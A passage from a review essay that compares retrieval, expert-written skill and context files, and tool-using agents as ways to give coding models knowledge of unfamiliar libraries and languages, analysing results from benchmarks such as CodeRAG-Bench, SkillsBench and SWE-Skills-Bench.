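In 2024, Wang, Asai and colleagues made these three measurements with ten search methods and ten models. Their benchmark, CodeRAG-Bench, has about 9,000 Python tasks and 25 million documents, including library documentation, tutorials, forum posts and public code. For most of the task sets, they also identified the documents needed for a correct solution.

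One part of the benchmark uses 300 real bug reports from GitHub projects, and the model has to edit the project's files. GPT-4o fixed 2.3% of the bugs with no files in its prompt, 21.7% with the files that the best search found, and 30.7% with the hand-picked files, which were the ones that the developers' own fix had changed. By the simple sum above, a search would reach 21.7% if it found the right files about two-thirds of the time. Even with the hand-picked files, GPT-4o failed on more than two-thirds of the bugs.

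Documentation for popular libraries did not help the stronger models. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, GPT-4o's score fell from 52.7% to 51.2% when it was given exactly the right pages. Wang, Asai and colleagues suspected that it had already memorised these libraries. To test this, they took the tasks in another set that involved its 20 least-used libraries. On these tasks, the right pages raised GPT-4o's score from 20.7% to 27.6% and GPT-3.5's from 17.2% to 24.1%.

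This result, which people often cite as evidence that retrieval helps most with unpopular libraries, is based on very few tasks. Every score on the subset is a multiple of 1/29, which suggests that the subset contains only 29 problems and that each of those two gains amounts to two more problems solved.

### Learning an unfamiliar library from its pages

Chen and colleagues provided much stronger evidence a year later. They chose four Python libraries that appear in fewer than 100,000 code files on GitHub: Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. Pandas, the popular library they used for comparison, appears in more than five million. In each of their 1,017 tasks, a model received a few lines of code and the output the finished program should print, and had to write the one missing call. For example, given two arrays and their sum, it had to call Ivy's `add` function.

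On Ibis, the average pass rate of four models was 19.3% without documentation, 57.1% with the five pages that BM25 ranked highest and 74.2% with only the right page. On Pandas, the corresponding rates were 56.3%, 80.0% and 91.0%. The models already did better on Pandas without documentation, so retrieval had less room to improve their results. All four were small or mid-sized models from 2024, and a frontier model from late 2026 would probably know more about Ibis without help.

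Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the pages to see which mattered. Without the example code, the pass rate of the strongest model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, fell from 66–82% across the four libraries to 22–39%. Removing the list of parameters made almost no difference. They concluded that examples contribute the most and that developers should include more of them in their documentation.

However, they had deliberately built each task from the example on the function's own page, so that the page contained the missing line, to estimate the most that retrieval could do. They then repeated the test on 133 Ivy functions that had more than one example, and left a different example on the page. The table shows the results when the model received only the right page.

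| Model | No documentation | Right page | Right page, example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |

Documentation still improved every model's results by 22 to 35 points. But the example now hurt performance, especially for the weaker models, which often copied it even though the task was different. A page of documentation should probably include examples, because they make the page much easier to find by search, but a single example can mislead a model.

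For a small library, the simplest solution may be to put all the documentation in the prompt instead of searching it. The Polars documentation covers 330 functions at an average of 206 tokens each, or about 68,000 tokens in total, which many current models could read in one prompt. Long prompts have drawbacks, though, and Tao and colleagues treat the boundary between retrieval and long prompts as an open question.

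### Interfaces, project code and similar code

Retrieval can also draw on the code of an existing project. In *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of material, alone and in every combination: the rest of the file that the new function belongs to, the interfaces of the project functions that it should call, and similar code from elsewhere in the project. The test functions came from real projects in two benchmarks, RepoExec and CoderEval. To find the upper limit, they used the correct answer, which a developer would not have, to identify exactly which project functions to supply and to search for similar code. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's pass rates.

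| Material in the prompt | RepoExec | CoderEval |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Similar code | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Interfaces | 25.6% | 25.7% |
| Rest of the file | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| Rest of the file and interfaces | 37.8% | 36.5% |
| All three | 29.9% | 19.6% |

Similar code added almost nothing by itself, and on CoderEval, adding it to the other two removed nearly all their benefit. Gu and colleagues say this is because most projects do not contain a second function that does the same job. The search always returns the five nearest matches, however distant, and the model follows them.

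Prompt length may also matter. The model solved some tasks when given only the interfaces but failed them when the rest of the file was added, and these tasks had much longer prompts. The interfaces came first, so in a long prompt they were far from the request.

Code from the same project can still be valuable. In one CodeRAG-Bench test, which involved completing functions in existing projects, GPT-4o solved 32.4% of tasks with no retrieved code and 62.2% with passages from the project itself. With public tutorials, forum posts or other people's code, it solved between 27.8% and 35.4%, and mixing these with the project's code lowered the score to 54.2%. Giagnorio and colleagues' models also did somewhat better in Gleam and MoonBit with worked examples than with documentation.

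These results are compatible if an example helps by showing calls and conventions but hurts when the model copies its logic. For Shiftbook, an old function that cancels a shift would be a poor template for one that moves a driver. But the old function might also update the noticeboard, an undocumented step that only a search of the project's code could reveal.

### A graph of functions joined to worked cases

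*DomAgent* combines documentation and examples, using each to check the other. It stores the documentation as a knowledge graph, a set of facts in the form "this function belongs to this package" or "this function has this description". It stores the examples in a separate case base of tasks with working solutions.

Good cases take engineers time to write, so the system picks a small set with broad coverage. It groups the functions in each package that have similar descriptions, then goes through the candidate cases and keeps only those that use a package or function group no earlier case has covered. It stops when the cases cover more than 90% of the packages and more than 90% of the groups.

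When a request arrives, DomAgent does the following:

1. A language model decides, for each package, whether the task needs it.
2. The system compares the embedding of the request with those of the function descriptions and keeps the closest.
3. It finds the cases whose descriptions are closest to the request, and chooses the one that shares the most packages with the functions from step 2.
4. A reasoning model compares the functions with the chosen case, drops those that look relevant but are not, and searches again if something is missing.
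5. The same model or a stronger one writes the code from the request, the remaining functions and the case.

Step 4 requires some training. Wang, Parthasarathy and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 500 general examples of calling the search tools, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using another model to judge whether the small model had kept the relevant material. This taught the model how to search, while the domain knowledge stayed in the documents.

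They tested the system on truck software. A truck's parts exchange messages over an internal network called CAN, and each task required a short function that reads or writes one of 776 signals on that network and converts the value to a standard form. Engineers wrote the tests. The table shows what each component of the system contributed.

| Help given | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a few fixed cases | 39.6% | 71.2% |
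| Knowledge graph | 70.9% | 87.8% |
| Worked cases | 84.6% | 91.1% |
| Both, in an ordinary pipeline | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| Both, with DomAgent's retrieval | 96.6% | 98.0% |

A seven-billion-parameter model came within two points of GPT-4o, and an ordinary pipeline produced most of the gain. The tasks suited retrieval well because they were short and followed a common pattern, so the signal's description and one similar function gave the model most of what it needed.

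The gains were much smaller on DS-1000, where Qwen rose from 29.3% to 39.2% and GPT-4o from 51.0% to 58.6%. The knowledge graph alone added only 0.2 points for GPT-4o, compared with 16.6 on the truck signals. This fits the earlier finding from CodeRAG-Bench, since GPT-4o's training data covered NumPy and Pandas but not Volvo's signals. The worked cases may also have inflated the DS-1000 scores. The benchmark's 1,000 tasks are variations on only 451 Stack Overflow questions, and the researchers built their case base from 300 of the tasks and tested on the other 700. If variations of one question were in both sets, the model sometimes had a near-copy of the answer.

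### Searching for a name the model has never seen

Critics of retrieval object that a model has to know something about a field before it can search it, because a request describes a goal rather than the functions listed in the documentation. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) ran into this problem when it used BM25 to add function signatures to the prompt. The signatures improved a measure of compatibility with the library by only 0.1 to 2.1 points, and the share of programs that passed tests by at most one point. The researchers blame the search, which often returned functions that were similar to the ones the code needed but not the same. They also suspect that some signatures clashed with a version of the library that the model remembered.

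One response is to search with a guess at the solution instead of the request. Gu and colleagues built AllianceCoder, which has a model break the task into steps and describe, in plain words, a function that might perform each step. It compares these with descriptions that a model wrote in advance for the project's real functions. For Shiftbook, the guess might be "a function that books a driver into a shift", which is much closer to the page on `reserve` than the original request was.

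When the prompt also included the rest of the file, AllianceCoder raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 29.0% to 34.9% on RepoExec and from 30.4% to 36.5% on CoderEval. GPT-4o-mini got the same CoderEval score when given exactly the right functions, although AllianceCoder's prompts contained fewer than half of them. This suggests that a model can often write correct code with only some of the functions it needs. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained less than two points on CoderEval, but even the right functions added only about two.

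*DeepGroundRepair* (2026), a system for deep-learning programs, has the model draft the code, then looks up each function in the draft. If the function exists, BM25 can find its page by name. If the model invented the function, the system uses it as an embedding query to find a real one with a similar meaning. A draft that calls `shiftbook.assign` would lead to the page on `reserve`.

Neither method helps if the model doesn't search. In *CodeCompass* (2026), agents had a tool that could show which parts of a program depend on which, and they ignored it in 51 of 88 trials. They scored 99.5% on average when they used it and 80.2% when they didn't. The tool may not have caused the whole difference, because the agents chose when to use it and used it far more on some kinds of task than on others. On one group of tasks, a compulsory checklist at the end of the prompt made the agents use the tool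 more often.

### Passages that mislead

Retrieval always returns something, and a wrong passage can be worse than none. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, when the five retrieved pages included the right one, the model's most common error was to choose a function from one of the other four. One task needed the Polars function `starts_with`, but the model used `ends_with`, whose page the search had also returned. It solved the task when given only the right page.

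Large code bases contain many such traps, including different functions with the same name and old utilities that should no longer be used (*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, 2026). *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) found that even when models only answered questions about a code base, their performance fell notably when the prompt contained irrelevant material. A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Investigating retrieval-augmented code generation for domain-specific tasks*, tested retrieval on quantum computing, cryptography and game development, and found that it improved some models and made others worse.

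The harm from retrieval depends on how much the model already knows. On Chen and colleagues' four unfamiliar libraries, 45% of the tasks went from failed to solved when Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B was given retrieved documents, and about 4% went from solved to failed. On the popular libraries of DS-1000, where GPT-3.5 had little to gain, adding documentation found by search lowered its score from 43.7% to about 37%.

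One remedy is to filter the results. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* describes pipelines that first narrow the search to the likely files, then to parts of those files, and finally run the code to check it. But filtering can throw away good passages. When Wang, Asai and colleagues used a second model to pick the best part of each tutorial, the pass rate fell from 27.4% to 9.1%.

Another remedy is to retrieve only when it is likely to help. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) recommends estimating how relevant the results are and leaving them out when in doubt. On the figures above, even a perfect rule would add only about four points for an unfamiliar library. It would help more on a team that mostly uses popular libraries and has a few private ones.

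### Wrong and outdated documents

Retrieval passes on whatever mistakes the documents contain. Chen and colleagues tested this by planting errors in their pages. Models coped fairly well with a nonexistent parameter, because the example code showed that they could leave it out. A wrong function name in the example code did more harm, cutting pass rates by a relative 37% for GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen, but only 5% for the larger Qwen. An example last updated before Shiftbook renamed `book` would contain this kind of error.

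Models can still write code that fails when they have the correct documentation. When Ashik and colleagues gave models a short description of a library change, only 42.6% of the programs that tried to use the change ran. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66.4%. Wrong arguments were the most common cause of the remaining crashes. Asking the models to reason first or to check their own code against the documentation raised the rate by about 11%, mostly because of the checking.

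Some systems avoid stale copies by looking up the official documentation when they receive a request. Young libraries that change every few weeks show why this is needed. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF file using LangChain, a popular library for building on language models. Three of its import lines, which tell Python where to find a library's components, failed with the current version because LangChain's developers had moved the components. Of 100 programs that Mistral and DeepSeek models wrote with libraries like this, 84 had at least one such error, most often a wrong location or a missing import.

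Majdoub and colleagues then built a system that lists the libraries a task needs, searches the web for their official pages, and extracts the import lines and short examples. One model writes the program from these. Another checks it against the documentation and the compiler's messages, and sends it back if something is wrong. On 300 tasks with five fast-changing libraries, errors in using the libraries fell by 38.1% for GPT-5 and by 54.6% for Mistral, the largest drop among the five models. The share of correct programs rose by 4% for GPT-5 and 16% for Llama 3.

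These figures come from the system's own designers, who counted a program as correct if it compiled and used its libraries properly, without testing whether it did the task. The live pages are only one part of the system, and Majdoub and colleagues found that removing any part made the results worse. Misra and colleagues similarly found that, among agents that could search the web for the right version of a library, every model did substantially better when it could also run its code.

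## The case for instructions written by experts

Documentation describes what each function of a library does, but it seldom gives the order in which to use the functions or the mistakes people make with them. Someone could read every page on Shiftbook and never learn about the noticeboard. People who favour expert instructions argue that specialists mainly contribute this kind of knowledge, in the form of a procedure to follow and a list of mistakes to avoid. It often fits on a page or two, so a company can give it to the model directly, without training or a search that might return the wrong passage.

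A short text by someone who knows the field can help, as the Cangjie grammar summary did for GPT-5. Where a model already writes the language well, advocates would fill the text with procedures and warnings instead of grammar. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), which draws on hundreds of sets of instructions used inside the company, recommends a "gotchas" section built up from the model's common failures. The writer doesn't have to be a programmer. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, product managers and analysts already write down their workflows this way.

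Such instructions may also remain useful after a model is replaced. According to Red Hat's *Building skills for AI agents*, instructions that record a company's workflows and institutional knowledge, such as the noticeboard rule, keep their value as models improve, while instructions that compensate for a model's weaknesses lose it.

### How a skill file is built and loaded

The usual format for such instructions is the skill file, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes it as an organised folder of instructions, scripts and resources, and since December 2025 the format has been an open standard that other companies' agents can use. The only compulsory part is a text file called SKILL.md, which has a header with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions themselves. For Shiftbook, it might look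 like this:

```
name: change-driver-shift
description: Change a driver's shift in Shiftbook. Use when a
  task moves, swaps or cancels a shift.

1. Find the end of the driver's last shift. Leave at least
   eleven hours before the next one.
2. Call reserve, not book, and pass the time zone.
3. Post the change to the noticeboard. Payroll reads from
   there, and you will see no error if you forget.
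4. Run check_payroll.py and fix anything it reports.
```

Documentation would cover the second step. The other three come from someone who has worked with the system.

The program that runs an agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is called a harness. It loads skill files in stages:

1. At the start of a session, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill file into the model's context.
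2. The model decides from the descriptions whether any of them fits the task.
3. If one does, the harness loads its instructions.
4. The model opens the reference documents, or runs the scripts, as it needs them.

The first stage uses about 100 tokens per skill file, according to O'Reilly's *Agent Skills Work*. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median instruction length of about 1,200 tokens across about 767,000 public skill files. A company with 50 typical files would use about 5,000 tokens at the start of each session, compared with more than 60,000 if the harness loaded everything.

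The drawback of this saving is that the model may not open a useful file if its description is poor. In its guide, Anthropic warns authors against descriptions such as "Helps with documents" and recommends stating when to use the file. It also advises keeping the instructions under 500 lines and moving details into separate documents.

A context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, belongs to one code repository, and the harness puts all of it into the context at the start of every session, whatever the task. This suits short facts that nearly every task needs, such as the command that runs the tests. Anthropic suggests creating a skill file when a section of CLAUDE.md has grown from a fact into a procedure.

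### What hand-picked skill files add

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to measure how much skill files help. Contributors from universities and companies proposed 400 tasks, and 87 passed review. Each task came with one or more skill files and a script that checks the result. The files had to be useful for a whole class of tasks, so reviewers rejected any that contained a task's own file names, constants or answers. The prompt did not mention the skill files, and the agent had to decide whether to use them.

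The newest version of the study covers 18 combinations of model and harness, with models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skill files and three times without. The skill files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

The gain was 11.6 points in software engineering and 28.8 in natural science. In the first version of the study, from February 2026, the average gain was almost the same (16.2 points), but the spread was wider, from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. That version had 84 tasks across 11 fields, fewer than eight per field on average, so the figures for single fields were not very reliable. Software engineering was near the bottom in both versions, probably because models' training data already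 covers it extensively.

One task gave agents records of river flow and asked which measuring stations had flooded. Without help, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and only 1.9% of attempts passed. The skill file named the distribution that the United States Geological Survey uses, Log-Pearson Type III, and showed how to fit it with a standard Python library. With the file, 68.5% of attempts passed. The agents could already write the code, but they had not chosen the method hydrologists use. In a factory-scheduling task, agents without help ignored the times when machines were closed for maintenance and never succeeded. A file outlining how to handle such constraints raised the pass rate to 55.6%.

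More instructions were not always better. Tasks with up to three skill files gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The tasks with the longest files gained only 0.7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that short, focused files work best. The evidence for this is limited, because the groups differed in their tasks as well as their files, and only five tasks had the longest files.

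Scores fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The biggest drop was 7.4 points, or four of the 54 attempts at that task, so some of these losses may be due to chance. Li and colleagues compared failed attempts with successful ones and found that the harmful files usually gave one elaborate procedure, with no guidance on when a simpler one would do. Some agents followed a procedure that was worse than their own first idea, and others could not debug the specialised tool the file prescribed.

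### Skill files that the model writes before the task

If a model can write good instructions for itself, specialists don't need to write them. To test whether models can do this, Li and colleagues had one session of a model write skill files for a task without solving it. A fresh session of the same model then attempted the task with those files. The table shows the pass rates for the three combinations they tested.

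| Harness and model | No skill files | Self-written | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Models scored 8 to 12 points worse with instruction files they had written themselves than with no files. In the first version of the study, which used older models, self-written files made almost no difference.

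Bad advice was only part of the reason. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers inspected, the second session never opened the files. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one attempt, writing the files sometimes used up the time for the task. Some files also stated errors as fact. For a task about a 3D scan, the model's file stated that the measurements were in millimetres and built in a conversion, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The expert's file warned against exactly that assumption. However, the researchers later changed the task's checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task description may have been ambiguous.

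### Ordinary public skill files

Li and colleagues chose their files from the top quarter by quality score. These averaged 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public files in general. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested files closer to those a developer would download. The revised study covers 98 public skill files for software engineering. For each file, the researchers wrote ten tasks in a real open-source project, based on what the file claimed to help with. Four combinations of harness and model attempted each task with and without the file, which made 3,920 pairs of attempts.

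The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the files and 76.9% with them. Four files had a significant positive effect, two had a significant negative effect, and the other 92 had no significant effect. These results may overstate the number of files that matter, because Han and colleagues used the usual 5% significance threshold, which about five of 98 useless files would cross by chance.

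The clearest help came from a file on Viper, a Go library that reads a program's settings. The file raised the score by 17.7 points on average, and by at least 10 in every combination. Without it, half of the attempts didn't use Viper. Agents instead wrote their own code to read the settings, which passed their own tests but failed the researchers' checks. With the file, all 40 attempts used the library.

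The clearest harm came from a file about asyncio, Python's system for running tasks concurrently, which lowered the score from 83.2% to 66.2%. A file of templates for GitHub's automation service also harmed one agent's work, even though it was relevant to the task. The task asked for four automation files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill file had a template for nearly the same thing, but its first line gave a different folder, `.github/workflows/`. Without the skill file, the agent had put everything in the right place. With it, the agent copied the template's location, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5% because the checker could not find the files.

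An earlier version of the study tested 49 files with one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that 39 of them did not change the pass rate. Three did harm, which Han and colleagues attributed to advice written for a different version of a framework than the project used. In the revised study, they attribute more of the harm to templates that override the task's instructions.

### Why the two results can both hold

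SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench seem to disagree about whether skill files work because they measured different things. Li and colleagues accepted a task only if it required specialist knowledge and was much easier with the skill files, so a gain was partly built into the selection. Han and colleagues selected files for a range of software jobs, many of which the agents could already do. For 24 of the 39 files that made no difference in the first version of their study, the agent solved every task without the file, so its score could not rise.

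The subjects differ too. SkillsBench includes hydrology and company filings, where a model may not know which method the profession uses. Public skill files on software engineering mostly cover popular tools, which models have seen many times in training. This resembles the results for retrieval, where documentation helped with unfamiliar libraries and did little for popular ones.

Han and colleagues argue that the value of a skill file is the difference between what the agent does with it and without it. Their example is a file for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool. Without the file, the small model GPT-5.4-mini, running in Codex, installed Vitest on only four of the ten tasks and submitted the rest without running the project's tests. With the file, it installed Vitest and ran the tests every time, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of model and coding agent nearly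 always installed Vitest unprompted, and the file gave them no consistent benefit.

The same skill file can help one agent and hurt another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models, each in three harnesses. On 32 of the tasks, the same skill files helped some of the nine model-harness combinations and hurt others. In some cases, the file recommended a procedure that one agent struggled to carry out.

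Cheng and colleagues also looked at how a developer might choose between public files. For each of 23 tasks, they took the benchmark's own file and the five files that a search ranked as most relevant from a collection of 37,596. In 23% of the comparisons, a lower-ranked file did better than the top one. They then ranked the candidates by whether each file covered the operations the task required. This raised the pass rate of the top choice by 4.35 to 5.80 points, which is one more task solved out of 23, or slightly better. Relevance to the topic is a rough guide to usefulness, and reading a file carefully before installing it seems to help only modestly.

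### Choosing from an installed library

In SkillsBench, the agent found only files that somebody had picked for the task. At the haulage company, an agent might find 50 files, most of them about invoices or vehicle repairs. It would have to notice from the descriptions that one applied, choose that file over similar ones, and follow it.

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, designed an experiment to measure how much of the benefit of skill files is lost when an agent has to choose them itself. Each agent attempts each task with no skill files, with files that a person has chosen for the task, and with a whole library from which the agent must choose. The difference between the last two conditions measures the loss. The design also covers memory, the notes that an agent keeps from earlier successful attempts. Memory can contain the same advice as a skill file, so if it is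 left on, it is unclear which of them helped.

The plan is to run 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in each of four harnesses. This would separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, which most earlier experiments cannot do because they run each model only in its maker's harness. As of the November 2026 version, the study has no results and only four tasks, all from materials science and biology. Until results appear, it is safer to treat the 16.6-point gain from SkillsBench as close to the most that good skill files can add on that benchmark's tasks than as the gain a company would see with a full library.

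### Context files

Developers have adopted context files quickly. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reports that 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents. The evidence that the files help agents solve more tasks is weak.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file. The agents attempted each task with that file, with a model-written file, and with none. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the model-written files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. On 300 tasks from popular projects, model-written files also made no significant difference. Costs rose in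 almost every case, by 20% or more on average with the model-written files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

The context files influenced how the agents worked. Agents used `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most context files describe how the project is organised, but these descriptions did not lead agents to the right files any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written context files for now, and limiting developer-written ones to requirements that an agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

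This advice fits the argument for expert instructions fairly well, since the noticeboard rule is the kind of requirement Gloaguen and colleagues would keep. But their experiment may understate the value of such rules, because the tests may not check them. All the projects were also in Python, and they note that models may already know enough about Python tools to make context files redundant. A context file for a Gleam or Cangjie project might help more.

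Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found a more favourable result on speed. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of output tokens fell by about 17%. They inspected 50 of the changes to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but did not measure whether the changes were correct.

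The two studies are hard to reconcile, since Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with a closely related model, and found that it took more steps and cost more with a context file. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines. They also used only context files that described the project's structure and conventions. They suspect that such a description saves the agent from exploring, but Gloaguen and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it. In Lulla and colleagues' study, the median total of tokens, including those the model read, hardly changed, so the saving in money may be small. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable change in correctness over 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, which is in line with Gloaguen and colleagues' result.

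Context files also go out of date. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, developers rarely delete old instructions, so the files keep growing. An outdated line can be worse than a missing one, because agents may follow it even when the code contradicts it (*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, 2026). Somebody at the haulage company has to remember to change `book` to `reserve` in the documentation, the skill file and the context file.

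### Instructions that a model writes from its surroundings

SkillsBench and the AGENTS.md study both suggest that models write poor instructions for themselves. An experiment with data agents, which answer questions by querying databases, had the opposite result. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about business data spread across several databases. More than 60% of its failures came from misreading the question, using the wrong table or column, or mismatching the identifiers that link tables. These are mostly gaps in knowledge about a particular company's data, which no model could have learned in training.

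Patel and colleagues gave the model 12 sample questions and access to all the databases, and asked it to write notes that would improve its accuracy. They then added the notes to the prompt for the remaining questions, which the model had not seen while writing them, and accuracy rose by 19 points. The notes took less than three minutes and $1.09 to produce, and were about 2.5 kilobytes long, roughly a page.

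A longer set of notes gave worse results. When the researchers asked the model to describe how the databases were organised, it spent almost an hour writing 162 kilobytes of notes. With these notes it explored the data in fewer steps, but its accuracy fell slightly. Patel and colleagues suspect that it relied on the notes too much, or that the notes fitted the 12 samples too closely. Similarly, project overviews in context files did not help.

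Several differences from SkillsBench could explain why self-written notes worked here. The model could learn from the databases and the sample questions. In SkillsBench, the model could look at the task's files while writing but was told not to solve the task, so it had to rely mainly on what it already knew. Patel and colleagues also used the same notes for many questions about the same data, so a fact the model discovered once was useful again. And they put the notes straight into the prompt, while many of the self-written files in SkillsBench went unopened.

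Feedback seems to matter as well. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote skill files for SkillsBench tasks before attempting them, and the share of tasks solved changed by between −5.8 and +2.3 points compared with no files. The models then revised their files up to five times after failed attempts. Another model labelled each instruction as followed, ignored or never needed by the agent. These labels help the reviser distinguish a wrong instruction, which it should correct, from a sound one that the agent skipped, which may only need clearer wording. After the revisions, the share of tasks solved was 22 to 25 points higher than with no skill files.

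That is a larger gain than the 16.6 points from experts' files, but the two figures aren't comparable. Tan and colleagues revised each file on the same task they scored it on, and stopped as soon as an attempt passed. A model that gets up to six attempts at a task will pass more often even if its notes don't improve, and some of the notes may fit only that task. The approach suits a job the haulage company repeats every week with the same checks, such as exporting the schedule to payroll. For a new kind of request, the company would still need a specialist.

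## The case for agents that learn by trying

Training, retrieval and written instructions all supply knowledge that somebody has gathered beforehand. A programmer who joins the haulage company instead opens the Shiftbook manual, writes a line, runs it, reads the error and tries again. People who favour agents argue that a capable model can work the same way, and that it needs a manual and a compiler more than it needs training.

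A new language has a manual and a compiler from its first release, but example programs take years to accumulate. Error messages also help with retrieval, because a developer's request seldom contains the name of the right function. If an agent writes `shiftbook.book`, a function that no longer exists, the error gives it something specific to look up. The programmer Armin Ronacher predicted in February 2026 that people would adopt new languages that models had seen little of, provided the languages were useful enough and their designers took account of how models are trained.

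### Learning Cangjie during the task

Shen and colleagues tested this view on Cangjie, the young language that models tend to fill with foreign syntax. Their agent could use only the official documentation and a way to compile and run code. They left out code from other developers, because a new language may not have any. The agent had six tools:

- `ViewStruct` shows how the documentation is organised, and `ViewDetail` opens one section of it.
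- `SemSearch` takes a question and finds the five passages closest to it in meaning.
- `TypeLookup` returns the documentation for a named type, including the operations it offers.
- `Execute` runs any piece of Cangjie code and returns its output or its errors.
- `Submit` runs a finished program on the public tests.

An attempt ended when a program passed the public tests or after 15 turns. The main task set was 155 short exercises that the researchers translated by hand from HumanEval. The table shows the share of tasks that each of three models solved with different kinds of help. In the retrieval rows, the model wrote its own search queries but could not run any code.

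| Help given | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| One round of retrieval | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Up to five rounds of retrieval | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| Full agent | 63.2% | 73.5% | 81.9% |

Documentation produced most of the improvement for the two models that knew almost no Cangjie, and the agent's other tools added 16 to 21 points to the best retrieval result. Nearly all the agents' programs that compiled were correct, but 14% to 29% of their final programs did not compile, even after up to 15 turns of reading errors and looking things up.

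The agents also did better than retrieval on two other kinds of task. Asked to translate 165 Java functions into Cangjie, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max solved none unaided, but as agents they solved 64.2% and 72.1% respectively. On 32 Cangjie programs with one bug each, the three models fixed 56% to 66% unaided and 72% to 91% as agents. The unaided scores were probably this high because the faulty program in the prompt already showed the models valid Cangjie.

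In one of its successful attempts, Qwen3-Max combined the tools to solve an exercise that required splitting a string and converting text to integers. It first searched for how to do each in Cangjie. It then tried to open a page that did not exist, went back to the table of contents and found the section on conversion. Before writing the whole function, it ran a few lines to check that the conversion worked. Its first complete version failed because a conversion in Cangjie returns a value that may be empty, and the code did not allow for that. After two more lookups, the next version failed because of a missing import. The agent looked up where the library was, added the import and passed the tests on turn 12.

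A single search before writing the code could not have covered all of this, because the agent learned what it needed to know from its own mistakes. The request alone gave it no reason to search for the missing import.

### What the tools contributed

Shen and colleagues removed the tools in turn and ran Qwen3-Max on the 155 exercises again.

| Version of the agent | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| All tools | 73.5% |
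| Without the two tools for browsing the documentation | 65.8% |
| Without `TypeLookup` | 57.4% |
| Without `SemSearch` | 53.5% |
| Without `Execute` and `Submit` | 53.5% |

Without a way to run code, the agent solved 83 exercises, one more than the same model with repeated retrieval. Better tools for reading the manual therefore added almost nothing unless the agent could also test what it had read. An agent that could run code but had no search tool did no better. The researchers say that an agent without search had to browse the documentation step by step and often ran out of turns, so a limit higher than 15 turns might have reduced this loss.

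With 155 exercises, chance can move a score by several points, so the six-exercise difference between losing `TypeLookup` and losing `SemSearch` means little. The last row also combines two effects. `Execute` gives the agent error messages, whereas `Submit` shows it whether the program passes some tests and lets it try again if not. The retrieval versions produced only one final answer. Some of the agent's lead may therefore come from repeated attempts at visible tests, which would help in Python too.

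### The fine-tuned rivals were small models

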